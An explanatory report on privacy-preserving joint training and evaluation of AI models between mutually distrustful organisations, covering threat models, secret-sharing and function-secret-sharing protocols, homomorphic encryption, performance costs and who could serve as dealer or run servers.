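# Joint AI training and evaluation between organisations that do not trust each other, without sharing model weights

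## The parties, the three jobs and what each side must keep

In joint AI training and evaluation without shared weights, several organisations build, adapt or test a machine-learning model together without handing their models or data to one another. They are typically AI companies, the cloud providers whose machines they rent, outside evaluators, and regulated organisations such as hospitals and banks, often with a public regulator. Each has something the others need. A hospital has patient records that an AI company cannot buy, the company has a model that the hospital could not afford to train, and an evaluator has test questions that lose most of their value once the company has read them.

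### What a model consists of

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the learned numbers in that chain. Whoever holds all the weights and the architecture (the plan of the layers, their widths and their connections) can run the model and alter it at will. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A weight's gradient, computed during training, is the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes.

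A single unit with weights 2 and −1 and input (3, 4) has an activation of 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. If the correct output is 5, the squared error is (2 − 5)² = 9, and the gradients are 2·(2 − 5)·3 = −18 for the first weight and 2·(2 − 5)·4 = −24 for the second. A training step moves each weight a little against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 2.18 and −0.76, and the output rises from 2 to 3.5. The gradients are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the two input values, so someone who sees only the gradients can learn that ratio.

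*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outsiders' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the outsider sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to train the model further. Even grey-box access can let an evaluator work out a model's internal width from its log-probabilities. A language model computes a score for each of perhaps 100,000 vocabulary entries from an internal vector of a few thousand numbers, so the lists of scores vary in only a few thousand independent directions. Counting these directions gives the length of the vector, which is the model's width. AI companies guard metadata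 of this kind, such as a model's size, number of layers and version.

### Who takes part and what each guards

The AI company, or lab, has the most secrets to keep. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists the weights first, which a thief could misuse and which, at the time, cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for a leading model. Architecture and training methods come next. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a design detail is worth money to a competitor. Training data are expensive to assemble and may contain users' private material, and hiding them makes a lab harder to sue for copyright infringement. A lab may also have reasons to be vague about which version of a model it has submitted for testing, because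 the version that scores best on safety may not be the one that sells best.

A cloud provider seldom brings its own secrets to the job, but everyone else's pass through its machines. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that the owner of a machine can in theory read all the data on it, and can also pretend to run the customer's program while running a different one and sending back false results.

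An outside evaluator keeps its test questions secret because, if they get into training data, a high score shows only that the model was trained on them. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators may also want to hide their methods and metrics. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. A lab would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and it keeps control of the model.

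Hospitals and banks hold records about people who never agreed to have them shared, and data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR restricts how those records may be used. A bank may also own a credit-scoring model that it regards as a trade secret, so like a lab, on a smaller scale, it has a model to protect. Regulators are the party that wants an answer. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and signatories of the accompanying Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues complain that nobody has defined "appropriate". A regulator's questions can themselves be dangerous if they concern cyberattacks or weapons. The labs see outside testing as an addition to their own. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model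 Forum, describes internal teams as doing the assessment and third parties as supporting it where appropriate.

### The three jobs

Organisations may want to train a model together. Suppose three hospitals each have a few hundred scans of a rare tumour, too few to train a reliable detector. They want one detector trained on all the scans, without any scan leaving its hospital.

One party may want to derive a model from one that another party owns. For example, a hospital might want a lab's language model to draft discharge letters in the hospital's style. It could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the lab's model. Or it could train a distilled copy, a smaller model that learns to imitate the large one's answers. The distilled copy runs without the original, so the lab gives up much more than it would with an adapter, even though it shares none of its weights.

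Or they may want to evaluate a model, as when Google let outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that Google could not read. Evaluation is the easiest of the three jobs to protect because it only has to release a score, which is a few digits. An adapter can contain millions of numbers and a trained model billions, and each of those numbers depends on somebody's private data.

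### Adversaries and collusion

Security engineers distinguish three properties that a system can fail to provide. Confidentiality means that nobody learns more than the parties agreed. Integrity means that the result is what the agreed computation actually produces. Availability means that those entitled to the result get it. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021), a survey of cryptographic protocols for joint computation, lists nearly the same three as privacy, correctness and guaranteed output delivery. Designers give up availability most readily. Many protocols offer only "security with abort", which allows a cheating party to get its own result and then stop the protocol before the others get theirs. Designers accept this partly because such protocols run faster and partly because nothing better is possible for some two-party tasks.

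A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. In an evaluation, a semi-honest lab runs the right model but keeps a copy of the questions, whereas a malicious lab might substitute a better-behaved model. Lindell also describes a covert party, which will cheat unless it expects to be caught. Protocols against covert parties detect cheating with a probability that the designers can set, though cheating that goes undetected may succeed completely. These protocols are useful where a party caught cheating would be fined or lose a customer.

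Parties collude when they secretly pool what they hold. Escudero (2022), in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*, models this as a single adversary who controls a set of parties, which covers both two companies that strike a deal and a hacker who breaks into both. The usual measure is t, the largest number of the n parties that the adversary can control without breaking the security guarantee. "Honest majority" means t < n/2. "Dishonest majority" allows t to go up to n − 1, so that each party is protected even if all the others collude. A single number is too crude when the parties differ. Escudero gives the example of three machines, one well defended and two weakly defended, where one would want security against a break-in at any one machine and also at both weak ones. If everyone is sure that one particular party will never be corrupt, they can simply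 send it their inputs and let it do the computation.

### A job in five lines

Cryptographers define security by comparison with that incorruptible party, whether it is real or imaginary. A protocol is secure if no adversary can do more harm in it than in an ideal world where a trusted outsider collects the inputs, computes, and hands each party its output. Lindell points out that people who use a protocol therefore do not need to understand how it works. They only need to ask whether they would be content if the trusted outsider did the job. Five lines are enough to describe that job: the inputs, the function, the output, who receives the output, and which coalitions must learn nothing more.

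In one of Escudero's examples, a businesswoman applies for a loan. The secret inputs are her financial records and the bank's model, a scoring algorithm. The function applies the algorithm to the records and outputs a yes or a no. Both sides receive this output, and neither may learn anything further.

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a collection of user requests they have flagged as attempts at misuse. The labs want a filter trained on both collections, a regulator wants to know how well the filter works, and a cloud provider supplies the machines.

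1. Inputs: A's flagged requests; B's flagged requests; 1,000 secret test requests, with the correct verdicts, from the regulator; nothing from the cloud.
2. Function: train a filter of an agreed design on both collections for an agreed number of steps, then count its correct verdicts on the test requests.
3. Output: the filter's weights, in two pieces that are useless apart, and the count, a number from 0 to 1,000.
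4. Recipients: one piece of the weights for each lab; the count for both labs and the regulator; nothing for the cloud.
5. Coalitions that must learn nothing more: A, B and the cloud together, and any smaller group among those three; the regulator on its own.

"Nothing more" means nothing beyond what the members put in, what they got out, and what can be inferred from these. If A and B pool their pieces, they will have the whole filter, which line five does not forbid. A and B must still not learn the test requests, even with the cloud's help. Lab A and the cloud together must not learn B's collection.

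Four parties can form fourteen coalitions, excluding the empty one and the one containing all four. Line five covers eight of them. The remaining six all include the regulator, so if an official passes material to lab A, lab B has no technical protection and must rely on the law. B might reasonably refuse to sign on those terms. Line five also rules out protocols that require an honest majority, because with four parties these tolerate only one corrupt party, and lab A colluding with the cloud makes two. The labs need a protocol for a dishonest majority, a different kind of protection, or more participants whom they can trust not to collude.

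A specification of this kind leaves two problems uncovered, and Lindell warns about both. First, parties may enter false inputs. If two people compare salaries under a perfect protocol, either can still enter a figure far above their real salary. Second, the output itself may reveal a secret. If two people compute only their average salary and it comes to 60,000, the one who earns 50,000 knows that the other earns 70,000.

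*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a checklist that includes these gaps. The paper uses "structured transparency" to mean enforcing an agreement on who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. Structured transparency has five components, which the paper explains using a letter as an example.

| Component | In a letter | In the two labs' filter |
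|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | the envelope | the cloud cannot read the flagged requests |
| Output privacy | leaving private matters out of the text | nobody can reconstruct requests from the count or the filter |
| Input verification | the signature | B's collection is genuine |
| Output verification | the wax seal | the filter came from the agreed training run |
| Flow governance | a safe whose combination only the recipient knows | no lab alone can order a second run |

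The components conflict with one another, since the easiest way to verify something is to look at it. Trask and his co-authors trace the difficulty to three problems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can use it for anything, restrained only by the threat of legal or social penalties. The bundling problem is that one fact can rarely be shared without revealing others. For example, a driver's licence shown as proof of age also discloses a name and address. Handing the material to an overseer deals with both problems but creates the recursive oversight problem, because the overseer now knows more than anyone else and somebody has to watch the overseer.

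### Why a contract may not be enough

In the simplest form of protection, the lab and evaluator sign a non-disclosure agreement and the lab promises not to log the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this is inadequate. They use P_M for what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E for what the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M overlap as well, the problem is mutual.

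In the first overlap, evaluators want log-probabilities, activations, a version of the model without its safeguards, and certainty about which version they are testing. The second overlap concerns the test questions. A lab doesn't need to read them, but it does need assurance that the evaluator is keeping within agreed bounds and handling its access securely. The natural way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator sends, which means seeing the questions.

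Current practice resolves the conflict in the lab's favour. Evaluators usually reach the model through an interface on the lab's servers, so the lab can read their questions. Some labs offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and his co-authors doubt that an outsider could verify it, and they do not know whether evaluators even get it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, acted on the same doubt when they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Evaluators cannot insist on better terms, because most evaluations are voluntary and a lab can withdraw. A penalty clause deters only breaches that somebody can detect, and a question that gets from a server log into next year's training data leaves hardly any trace except a better score. Leaks can also result from carelessness. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box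 GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists among its threats an evaluator who stores login details in an unsecured place.

Contracts still have much to recommend them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. They suggest borrowing methods from those trades, such as letting only part of an audit team see certain material, on site and under a restrictive agreement. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, document-review rooms and escorts, and they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. Even Trask and colleagues, who built a technical alternative in 2026, acknowledge that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test questions confidential. Their own pilot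 still needed legal agreements, which, together with code review, were its main bottleneck.

Secrecy between the two sides can also limit what an evaluation finds. After the evaluator ARC (now METR) had audited one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped ARC find more if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the lab can help by giving the evaluator more access and information, and that some duplicated effort is acceptable in exchange for independence.

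Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different assets. In the precedents from auditing, the owner of a secret admits a few vetted visitors to premises it controls and records every file they open. Contracts work well there, and they suit a lab that is worried about its weights. But when an evaluator sends secret questions to a lab's server, the lab controls the premises and keeps the records. A promise from the lab may be enough if the evaluator means to use the questions once. If it hopes to use them for years, it is relying on a promise it cannot check. Bucknall and his co-authors also consider a neutral intermediary with full sight of both sides. This is the incorruptible party again, but as a real institution that both sides must agree to trust.

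### Three protections and what each asks the parties to trust

Cryptographic protocols let the parties compute on encrypted or split numbers, so that only the agreed output becomes readable. The parties must trust the mathematics and the software on their own machines. In many protocols, they must also trust that no more than a stated number of parties will collude.

Attested hardware provides an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The parties check a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave, then send their secrets into it. They must trust the chip's manufacturer and that software, and assume that the manufacturer is unlikely to collude with the cloud provider.

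The parties can also divide the work. Each trains on its own data or holds only some of the model's layers, and they exchange gradients or activations. They must trust that these messages reveal little and that the holders of different parts of the model will not combine them.

Cryptographic methods are slow. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages, as Trask and colleagues noted in 2020. Enclaves are far faster, but they require trust in a few companies, and a cloud provider that also designs the chips could break the protection without colluding with anyone. Division adds the least overhead but gives the weakest protection, because gradients can disclose information, as in the example of the unit with two weights. For labs A and B, the choice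 depends largely on line five. An enclave will serve them if they fear each other more than they fear the cloud provider and its chip supplier. If they fear the cloud provider most, they will want cryptography and will need to check whether it is fast enough for their work.

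## Computing on secret-shared weights and data

If labs A and B use cryptography for their filter, they will probably choose secret sharing. Each lab splits every secret number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each server that will do the computation. A single share reveals nothing, but the servers can calculate on their shares and combine the results only at the end. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation (MPC).

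### Sharing and adding

The servers work with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed size, as hours do on a clock. Mathematicians call such a system a ring. Real protocols usually wrap at 2⁶⁴ because processors already do arithmetic that way. A smaller example could wrap at 256, so that 255 + 1 = 0 and −1 is the same number as 255.

To share x = 7 between two servers, its owner draws a uniformly random number between 0 and 255, say 200, and gives it to the first server. The second server gets 7 − 200 = −193, which is 63 modulo 256. The two shares add up to 263, which is 7 modulo 256. The second share is as random as the first, because subtracting a uniformly random number from any secret gives a uniformly random result. Neither server can tell from its own share whether the secret is 7 or any other number, however much computing power it has.

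Suppose the servers also hold y = 5, as the shares 90 and 171. To add x and y, each server adds its own two shares. The first gets 290, which is 34 modulo 256, and the second gets 234. These sum to 268, which is 12 modulo 256, the correct result for 7 + 5. The servers exchange no messages. They can also multiply by a publicly known number without exchanging messages, so they can compute a layer of a neural network with public weights by each applying the weights to its own shares.

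### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If x₀ and x₁ are the shares of x, and y₀ and y₁ are the shares of y, the product is x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁. The first server can compute the first term and the second server the last, but neither can compute the middle two terms alone, because each server holds only one factor of each.

Donald Beaver found the standard solution in 1991. Before the computation starts, someone picks two random numbers, a and b, computes their product c, and gives the servers shares of all three. The three numbers are called a Beaver triple. Suppose the triple is (3, 9, 27).

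1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The servers exchange the results and add them, which opens x − a = 4 and y − b = −4 to both.
3. Each server computes its share of c + 4b − 4a + 4·(−4). In total this is 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35.

The formula works because x is a + 4 and y is b − 4, and multiplying these out gives the same four terms. If the servers hold a as 150 and 109, b as 20 and 245, and c as 100 and 183, and only the first server subtracts the 16, they finish with 76 and 215. These add up to 291, which is 35 modulo 256.

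The servers learn nothing about x from the 4, since a could have been anything. But they can use each triple only once, because if the same a masked two secrets, the difference between the opened values would equal the difference between the secrets.

For neural networks, the servers use triples made of whole matrices. Multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix takes about 75 million multiplications, but the servers open only the entries of the two masked matrices, about 690,000 numbers, which they can send all at once. An exchange like this, in which each side waits for the other's message, is called a round.

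### Fractions, comparisons and the costly functions

Weights and activations are fractions, but the ring contains only whole numbers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a power of two and rounds the result. With 16 fractional bits the factor is 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so 1.5 becomes 98,304 and 0.25 becomes 16,384. Multiplying these encodings gives 1,610,612,736, which contains the factor twice. Dividing by 65,536 gives 24,576, the encoding of 0.375. This division, called truncation, has to follow every multiplication of fractions. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026), each server truncates its own share without exchanging messages. The result is off by at most one in the last bit, except for a small probability of a larger error, which grows as the value nears the edge of the ring.

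Comparisons are the main difficulty. Suppose the first server holds 200. If the secret is 7, the other share is 63, and if the secret is −7, which is 249 in this ring, the other share is 49. The first server holds 200 in both cases, so it cannot determine the sign from its own share. The sign depends on how digits carry when the two shares are added, and working out the carries takes information from both servers. In the traditional method, the servers convert their shares into shares of single bits and run an adding circuit on them. The simplest such circuit takes about 64 rounds for 64-bit numbers.

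Transformers, the networks behind language models, depend on three functions that need comparisons or division. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For numerical stability, it first subtracts the largest score from every score. The servers find the largest score by comparing scores in pairs, which takes seven successive levels of comparisons for 128 scores. GELU is a smooth function that maps very negative numbers to about zero and leaves large positive ones unchanged. Layer normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, which requires the reciprocal of a square root.

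*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces these functions with combinations of sums and products. Its GELU is zero below −4, the input itself above 3, and one of two polynomials in between, with a largest error of about 0.014. Openly picking the right piece would reveal roughly where the input lies, so the servers compute all the pieces and multiply each by a secret bit that is 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others. For the exponential of a negative number x, they compute 1 + x/32 and square it five times, and they return zero if x is below −14. Each squaring multiplies secrets and must wait for the one before. A matrix product takes one round whatever its size, so these small functions can account for most of the waiting.

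### Function secret sharing and preprocessing

Function secret sharing reduces the waiting by splitting a function instead of a number. A trusted party, the dealer, makes two keys for a function g and gives one to each server. For any input z, each server uses its key to compute an output, and the two outputs add up to g(z). One key alone reveals nothing about g.

For example, a function on inputs from 0 to 7 that is 1 below a secret threshold of 6 and 0 otherwise can be written as the table 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The dealer could give the first server a table of eight random numbers and the second server the original table minus the random one. Each server would then look up entry z in its own table, and neither table alone would reveal where the ones stop. For 63-bit inputs, such a table would have 2⁶³ entries. Practical schemes compress it into a key of roughly one 128-bit word per input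 bit, or about a kilobyte.

Both servers must use the same z, so z has to be public, but the number x they want to test is secret, so they mask it. The dealer draws a random r and gives the servers shares of it, and they open x + r, which looks random. The sign of x then depends on three things: the top bit of x + r, which is public; the top bit of r, which the dealer has shared out; and whether the remaining bits of x + r form a smaller number than those of r. The keys compute this last comparison, which is between a public number and a secret threshold. If x = −7 and r = 100, the servers open 93. Both top bits are 0 and 93 is below 100, so x is negative. If x were 7 with the same r, they would open 107, which is above 100, so x would be positive.

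In the version that Pentyala and colleagues use, computing ReLU, a simpler function than GELU that sets negative numbers to zero, takes three rounds, in which each server sends 40 bytes.

Triples, masks and keys do not depend on anyone's data, so the dealer can produce them in advance, in a preprocessing (or offline) phase. The servers use them up in the online phase, once the inputs arrive. Published speeds usually cover only the online phase.

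### What a language model costs

*SIGMA* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues) introduced the first complete system for running transformers with function secret sharing. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaced SIGMA's hand-written protocols for nonlinear functions with a compiler. The compiler takes a function described as a list of intervals, with a polynomial for each, and turns it into two key evaluations on the masked number. One gives the servers shares of all the comparison bits they need, and the other gives them shares of the coefficients of the right polynomial. The servers then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples, without learning which interval the unmasked number is in. Masking can split an interval in two, depending on the mask, so the number of intervals could leak information. FuseFSS therefore pads every instance to the same shape, which in one test raised the time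 for a GELU from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

The setting has two semi-honest servers that do not collude, each with a graphics processor, and a "conceptual dealer" that supplies the keys. BERT-base, a language model from 2018 with 110 million weights, takes 1.15 seconds on 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each server sends 0.89 GB, compared with 1.61 seconds and 1.06 GB for Sigma. LLaMA-3.1-8B, with eight billion weights, takes 10.6 seconds on 64 tokens, compared with 12.5 seconds for Sigma. For the BERT and GPT models that Ma and colleagues checked, accuracy on standard tests stays within 0.6 percentage points of that of the ordinary models.

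The LLaMA run also uses 160 GB of key material, which takes 6.6 seconds to generate and can be used for only one pass. One pass produces one new token, enough to answer a multiple-choice question. If a regulator asked 1,000 such questions of 64 tokens each, one at a time, the servers would need about three hours and 160 terabytes of keys. A written answer needs another pass for each additional token, although later passes can reuse some of the work.

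FuseFSS treats the architecture and the weights as public unless stated otherwise. It hides the client's input and everything computed from it. This suits a hospital that wants to use an open model on rented servers, but the timings do not apply to a lab that wants to hide its weights. Ma and colleagues say that their protocols also combine with secret-shared weights. Every layer then multiplies two secrets, so 10.6 seconds is better read as a lower limit for that case.

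PUMA does hide the weights. It was the first system to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B under MPC. Its abstract gives "around 5 minutes" for one token, and the measured time was 200 seconds for an eight-token input, with 1.8 GB of traffic. PUMA splits each number into three pieces and gives each of three servers two of them. Multiplying two secrets then produces nine terms, and for each term at least one server holds both factors, so the servers need no triples and no dealer. But any two servers together hold all three pieces and can reconstruct the secrets.

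| | PUMA | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Model and input | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | LLaMA-7B, 16 tokens |
| Time for one pass | 200 s | 5.6 s |
| Servers | three, ordinary processors | two, graphics processors |
| Weights | secret | public by default |
| Dealer | none | one, which supplies 69 GB of keys |
| Collusion that breaks it | any two servers | both servers, or the dealer and one server |

Some of the thirty-five-fold difference comes from hardware and better protocols, and the rest from hiding less and trusting a dealer, but these effects cannot be separated using the two papers. Training takes far more computation than a single pass under either system, because each step needs a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of every secret weight.

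### How the cost depends on what is hidden

Pentyala and colleagues measured this effect on one model while competing in iDASH 2026, a privacy and security contest. Entrants in the third track had to predict quickly how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. A drug company's unreleased molecules are valuable secrets, but the proteins usually come from public databases. The contest therefore kept only the drug secret and treated the protein and the model's weights as public.

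The team designed a model, SlimDTA, for these rules. Their reference model represents the drug as a graph of atoms, which requires multiplying secret matrices by each other. SlimDTA represents the drug as a line of text, so every matrix product on the drug involves public weights and needs no messages. The team kept the drug part of the model small and put 98% of the arithmetic into the protein part, which the servers can run in the ordinary way. SlimDTA has 4.5 times fewer weights than the relevant part of the reference model and is about as accurate.

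When only the drug is secret, a prediction needs 12,624 comparisons. Each server sends 40 bytes per comparison and nothing else, for a total of 0.505 MB. When the drug, the protein and the weights are all secret, the same model needs about 435,000 comparisons and each server sends 41.5 MB, 82 times as much. The comparisons account for about 17 MB of this. Most of the rest presumably comes from the matrix products, which now multiply secret values by other secret values. Without function secret sharing, the fully secret version would need 481 MB.

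SlimDTA won the contest at 8 to 9 milliseconds per prediction, averaged over batches of 64. The organisers did not time the dealer. In the team's own tests, the dealer took 78 seconds to prepare a batch of 512 predictions. That is 152 milliseconds per prediction, about fifteen times as long as the online computation.

A factor of 82 will not carry over to a language model, which has no large public part to move the work into. Even so, before hiding something, the parties should ask who would be harmed if it became public. Labs A and B have agreed on the design of their filter, so they have no reason to take on the overhead of hiding its architecture.

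### Two labs in different regions

Most published timings come from servers in the same room. Ma and colleagues give a formula for other networks:

T = T_comp + 2B/W + R·L

T_comp is the computing time, B the amount of data each server sends, W the bandwidth in one direction, R the number of rounds and L the round-trip time. The factor of 2 counts sending and receiving separately.

For BERT-base, the computing time is 1.02 seconds and B is 0.891 GB. Ma and colleagues project a total of 9.94 seconds for a link with 0.4 GB per second and a delay of 4 milliseconds. Sending the data takes 2 × 0.891/0.4 = 4.46 seconds. That leaves 4.46 seconds for the rounds, which implies about 1,115 rounds at 4 milliseconds each. Their projection for a faster link gives the same number of rounds.

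Suppose lab A's and lab B's servers are on opposite sides of a continent, connected by a good link that carries 1 GB per second with a delay of 70 milliseconds. The total time is 1.02 + 1.78 + 1,115 × 0.07, or about 81 seconds, of which 78 are spent waiting for messages to travel. Ten times the bandwidth would save 1.6 seconds.

This estimate may be high. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) puts Sigma at 34 seconds for the same model, delay and bandwidth, which implies about 450 rounds. Either way, a job that takes a second or two in one room takes about 30 to 90 seconds across a continent.

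Processing many inputs together takes much less time per input, because they can share communication rounds. With batches of 128, Huang and colleagues estimate 0.44 BERT-base inputs per second over this link, or an average of 2.3 seconds each. An evaluation with 1,000 fixed questions can be batched this way, but the turns of a conversation cannot, because each question depends on the last answer.

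The keys then have to travel from the dealer to the servers. When Huang and colleagues include the offline phase, the rate over the same link falls to one input every 24 seconds. A server that runs out of keys has to wait for more, and in one of their simulations the wait exceeded 300 seconds. They also found that the cost depends mainly on the volume of data. At their price of two cents per gigabyte for a dedicated cloud connection, moving the 160 GB for one LLaMA pass would cost $3.20, and 1,000 questions would cost $3,200.

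### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption avoids the need for servers to communicate with each other during the computation. One party encrypts its data and sends it to another, which computes on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the first party can decrypt.

A toy scheme for single bits shows the principle. The secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, its owner adds a small even number, the noise, and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 404 = 409. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. A server can multiply the two encryptions without the key. The product is 292,026, which leaves a remainder of 35. That is odd, so the product correctly decrypts to 1. But the remainders have grown from 7 and 5 to 35. If the server multiplies by 409 again, the remainder grows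 to 175, which is more than 101 and wraps around to 74. That is even, so the result wrongly decrypts to 0.

Real schemes use much larger numbers but have the same problem. The server has to reset the noise before it grows too large, using a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, note that one bootstrapping takes several milliseconds at best, while basic MPC operations take nanoseconds or microseconds of processor time. They estimate that homomorphic encryption requires a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as MPC, or more.

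Huang and colleagues compared homomorphic encryption with function secret sharing on the same hardware. They estimate that BERT-base would take 149 seconds under homomorphic encryption, regardless of network speed. Its largest layer would need about 112 GB of graphics memory, because an encrypted number can take thousands of times the space of a plain one. Function secret sharing takes 2.3 seconds within one building. Over a slow long-distance link of 70 MB per second, it takes 47 seconds if the keys are already in place and 301 seconds if they are not, so in the second case homomorphic encryption is faster. Homomorphic encryption is also faster for some very small models. ResNet-20, an image classifier with 270,000 weights, takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 7 seconds under function secret sharing.

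Who has to be trusted may matter more than speed. In the homomorphic encryption systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the server keeps its weights unencrypted on its own machine, and the client holds the only key. A lab and a hospital could work like this without a dealer or any neutral third party. However, homomorphic encryption can only add and multiply, so every other function needs a polynomial substitute, and the system they used for BERT replaces the search for the largest score with a constant. Computing power tends to improve faster than long-distance network delay, which is limited by the speed of light, so homomorphic encryption should become more competitive. But Huang and colleagues calculate that even if computing improved a hundred times more than networks did, homomorphic encryption would still not match the online speed of function secret sharing.

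### Protection against servers that cheat

PUMA, FuseFSS and SlimDTA all assume semi-honest servers. Under Beaver's method, a malicious server can change a result by 1 without being detected by adding 1 to its share of that result.

The usual defence against a server that alters its shares is to attach a secret tag to each value. Suppose numbers wrap around at 101 and two servers hold shares of a secret key, 37, which neither has in full. For the value 7, they also hold shares of the tag, 7 × 37 = 259, which wraps to 57. A server that raises the value by 1 must raise the tag by 37 to match. Without the key, it has about a one in a hundred chance of guessing the right change, and almost no chance with the much larger numbers used in practice. The servers check the tags before they release the output and stop if a check fails. Tagging gives each server at least twice as many numbers to store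 and process.

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of protection to neural networks that run on function secret sharing, where the comparison keys also need authentication. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARK as the state of the art for two parties, and offers a malicious-secure version of a comparison scheme whose keys are half the usual size. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer, their malicious-secure system, runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast in the online phase as several semi-honest systems, or faster. The comparison includes BumbleBee and BOLT, which are much slower than Sigma, so the result does not show that a system can protect against cheating without slowing down.

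Semi-honest security may be enough for companies that sign contracts with each other and keep logs, if the aim is to prevent snooping. It is a poor fit where one side gains from a particular answer, as a lab does in a safety evaluation. Even malicious security does not stop a party from supplying false inputs or prevent the output from revealing a secret, the two problems Lindell warned about.

### Who could be the dealer, and who could run the servers

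The dealer never sees an input, but it knows every mask. If it passes the masks to one server, that server can subtract them from the values it saw during the run and recover all the secrets. Competitors therefore need a dealer that neither can persuade to collude. *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance on a trusted party as the weak point of function secret sharing and proposes a distributed form. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues) uses protected hardware only for the dealer's task, so the data never enter it.

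The two parties can also generate the random material themselves, without a dealer, as in BOLT and BumbleBee. When Ma and colleagues ran both on BERT with 128 tokens, BumbleBee took 290 seconds and BOLT took about 300 to 350, with 58 GB of traffic. FuseFSS takes 1.15 seconds, but it ran on GPUs and the other two ran on CPUs, so its use of a dealer explains only part of the difference.

The servers must belong to organisations that will not collude. Liu and colleagues reject the cheap option of renting both servers from the same cloud provider, because one dishonest employee could read the memory of both. Using two providers is safer but usually means a long-distance link and charges for outgoing data.

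Liu and colleagues propose putting servers with different owners close together. Two large cloud companies could build small data centres in the same city block, with separate staff, and connect them with fibre. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500. Messages would cross in microseconds, so the 1,115 rounds of the BERT example would take about a hundredth of a second. Hospitals and banks could then send one share of their data to each company. Liu and colleagues know of no such service. They expect the companies' reputations to deter collusion, which is plausible for hospitals' data. AI labs are in a harder position, because the largest cloud companies also build or finance competing models.

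Labs could instead place their own machines in a building run by a colocation company, which supplies power and network connections but not the software. The company's staff would still have physical access to both machines, and might attach a device that reads the memory. Liu and colleagues suggest having an employee stand guard, or keeping each machine in a cage that wipes it if someone opens the cage, though nobody has yet developed such cages for this purpose.

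Labs A and B could each run one server. The regulator would then be a natural dealer, because line five of the labs' specification already gives neither lab protection if the regulator colludes with the other. B would have to keep its server off the shared cloud, since line five protects B if A and the cloud collude. But with only two servers, A and B could pool their shares and read the regulator's 1,000 test requests. The regulator therefore needs to run a third server, and then it can no longer be the dealer, because a party that knows the masks and sees the masked values can read everything by itself.

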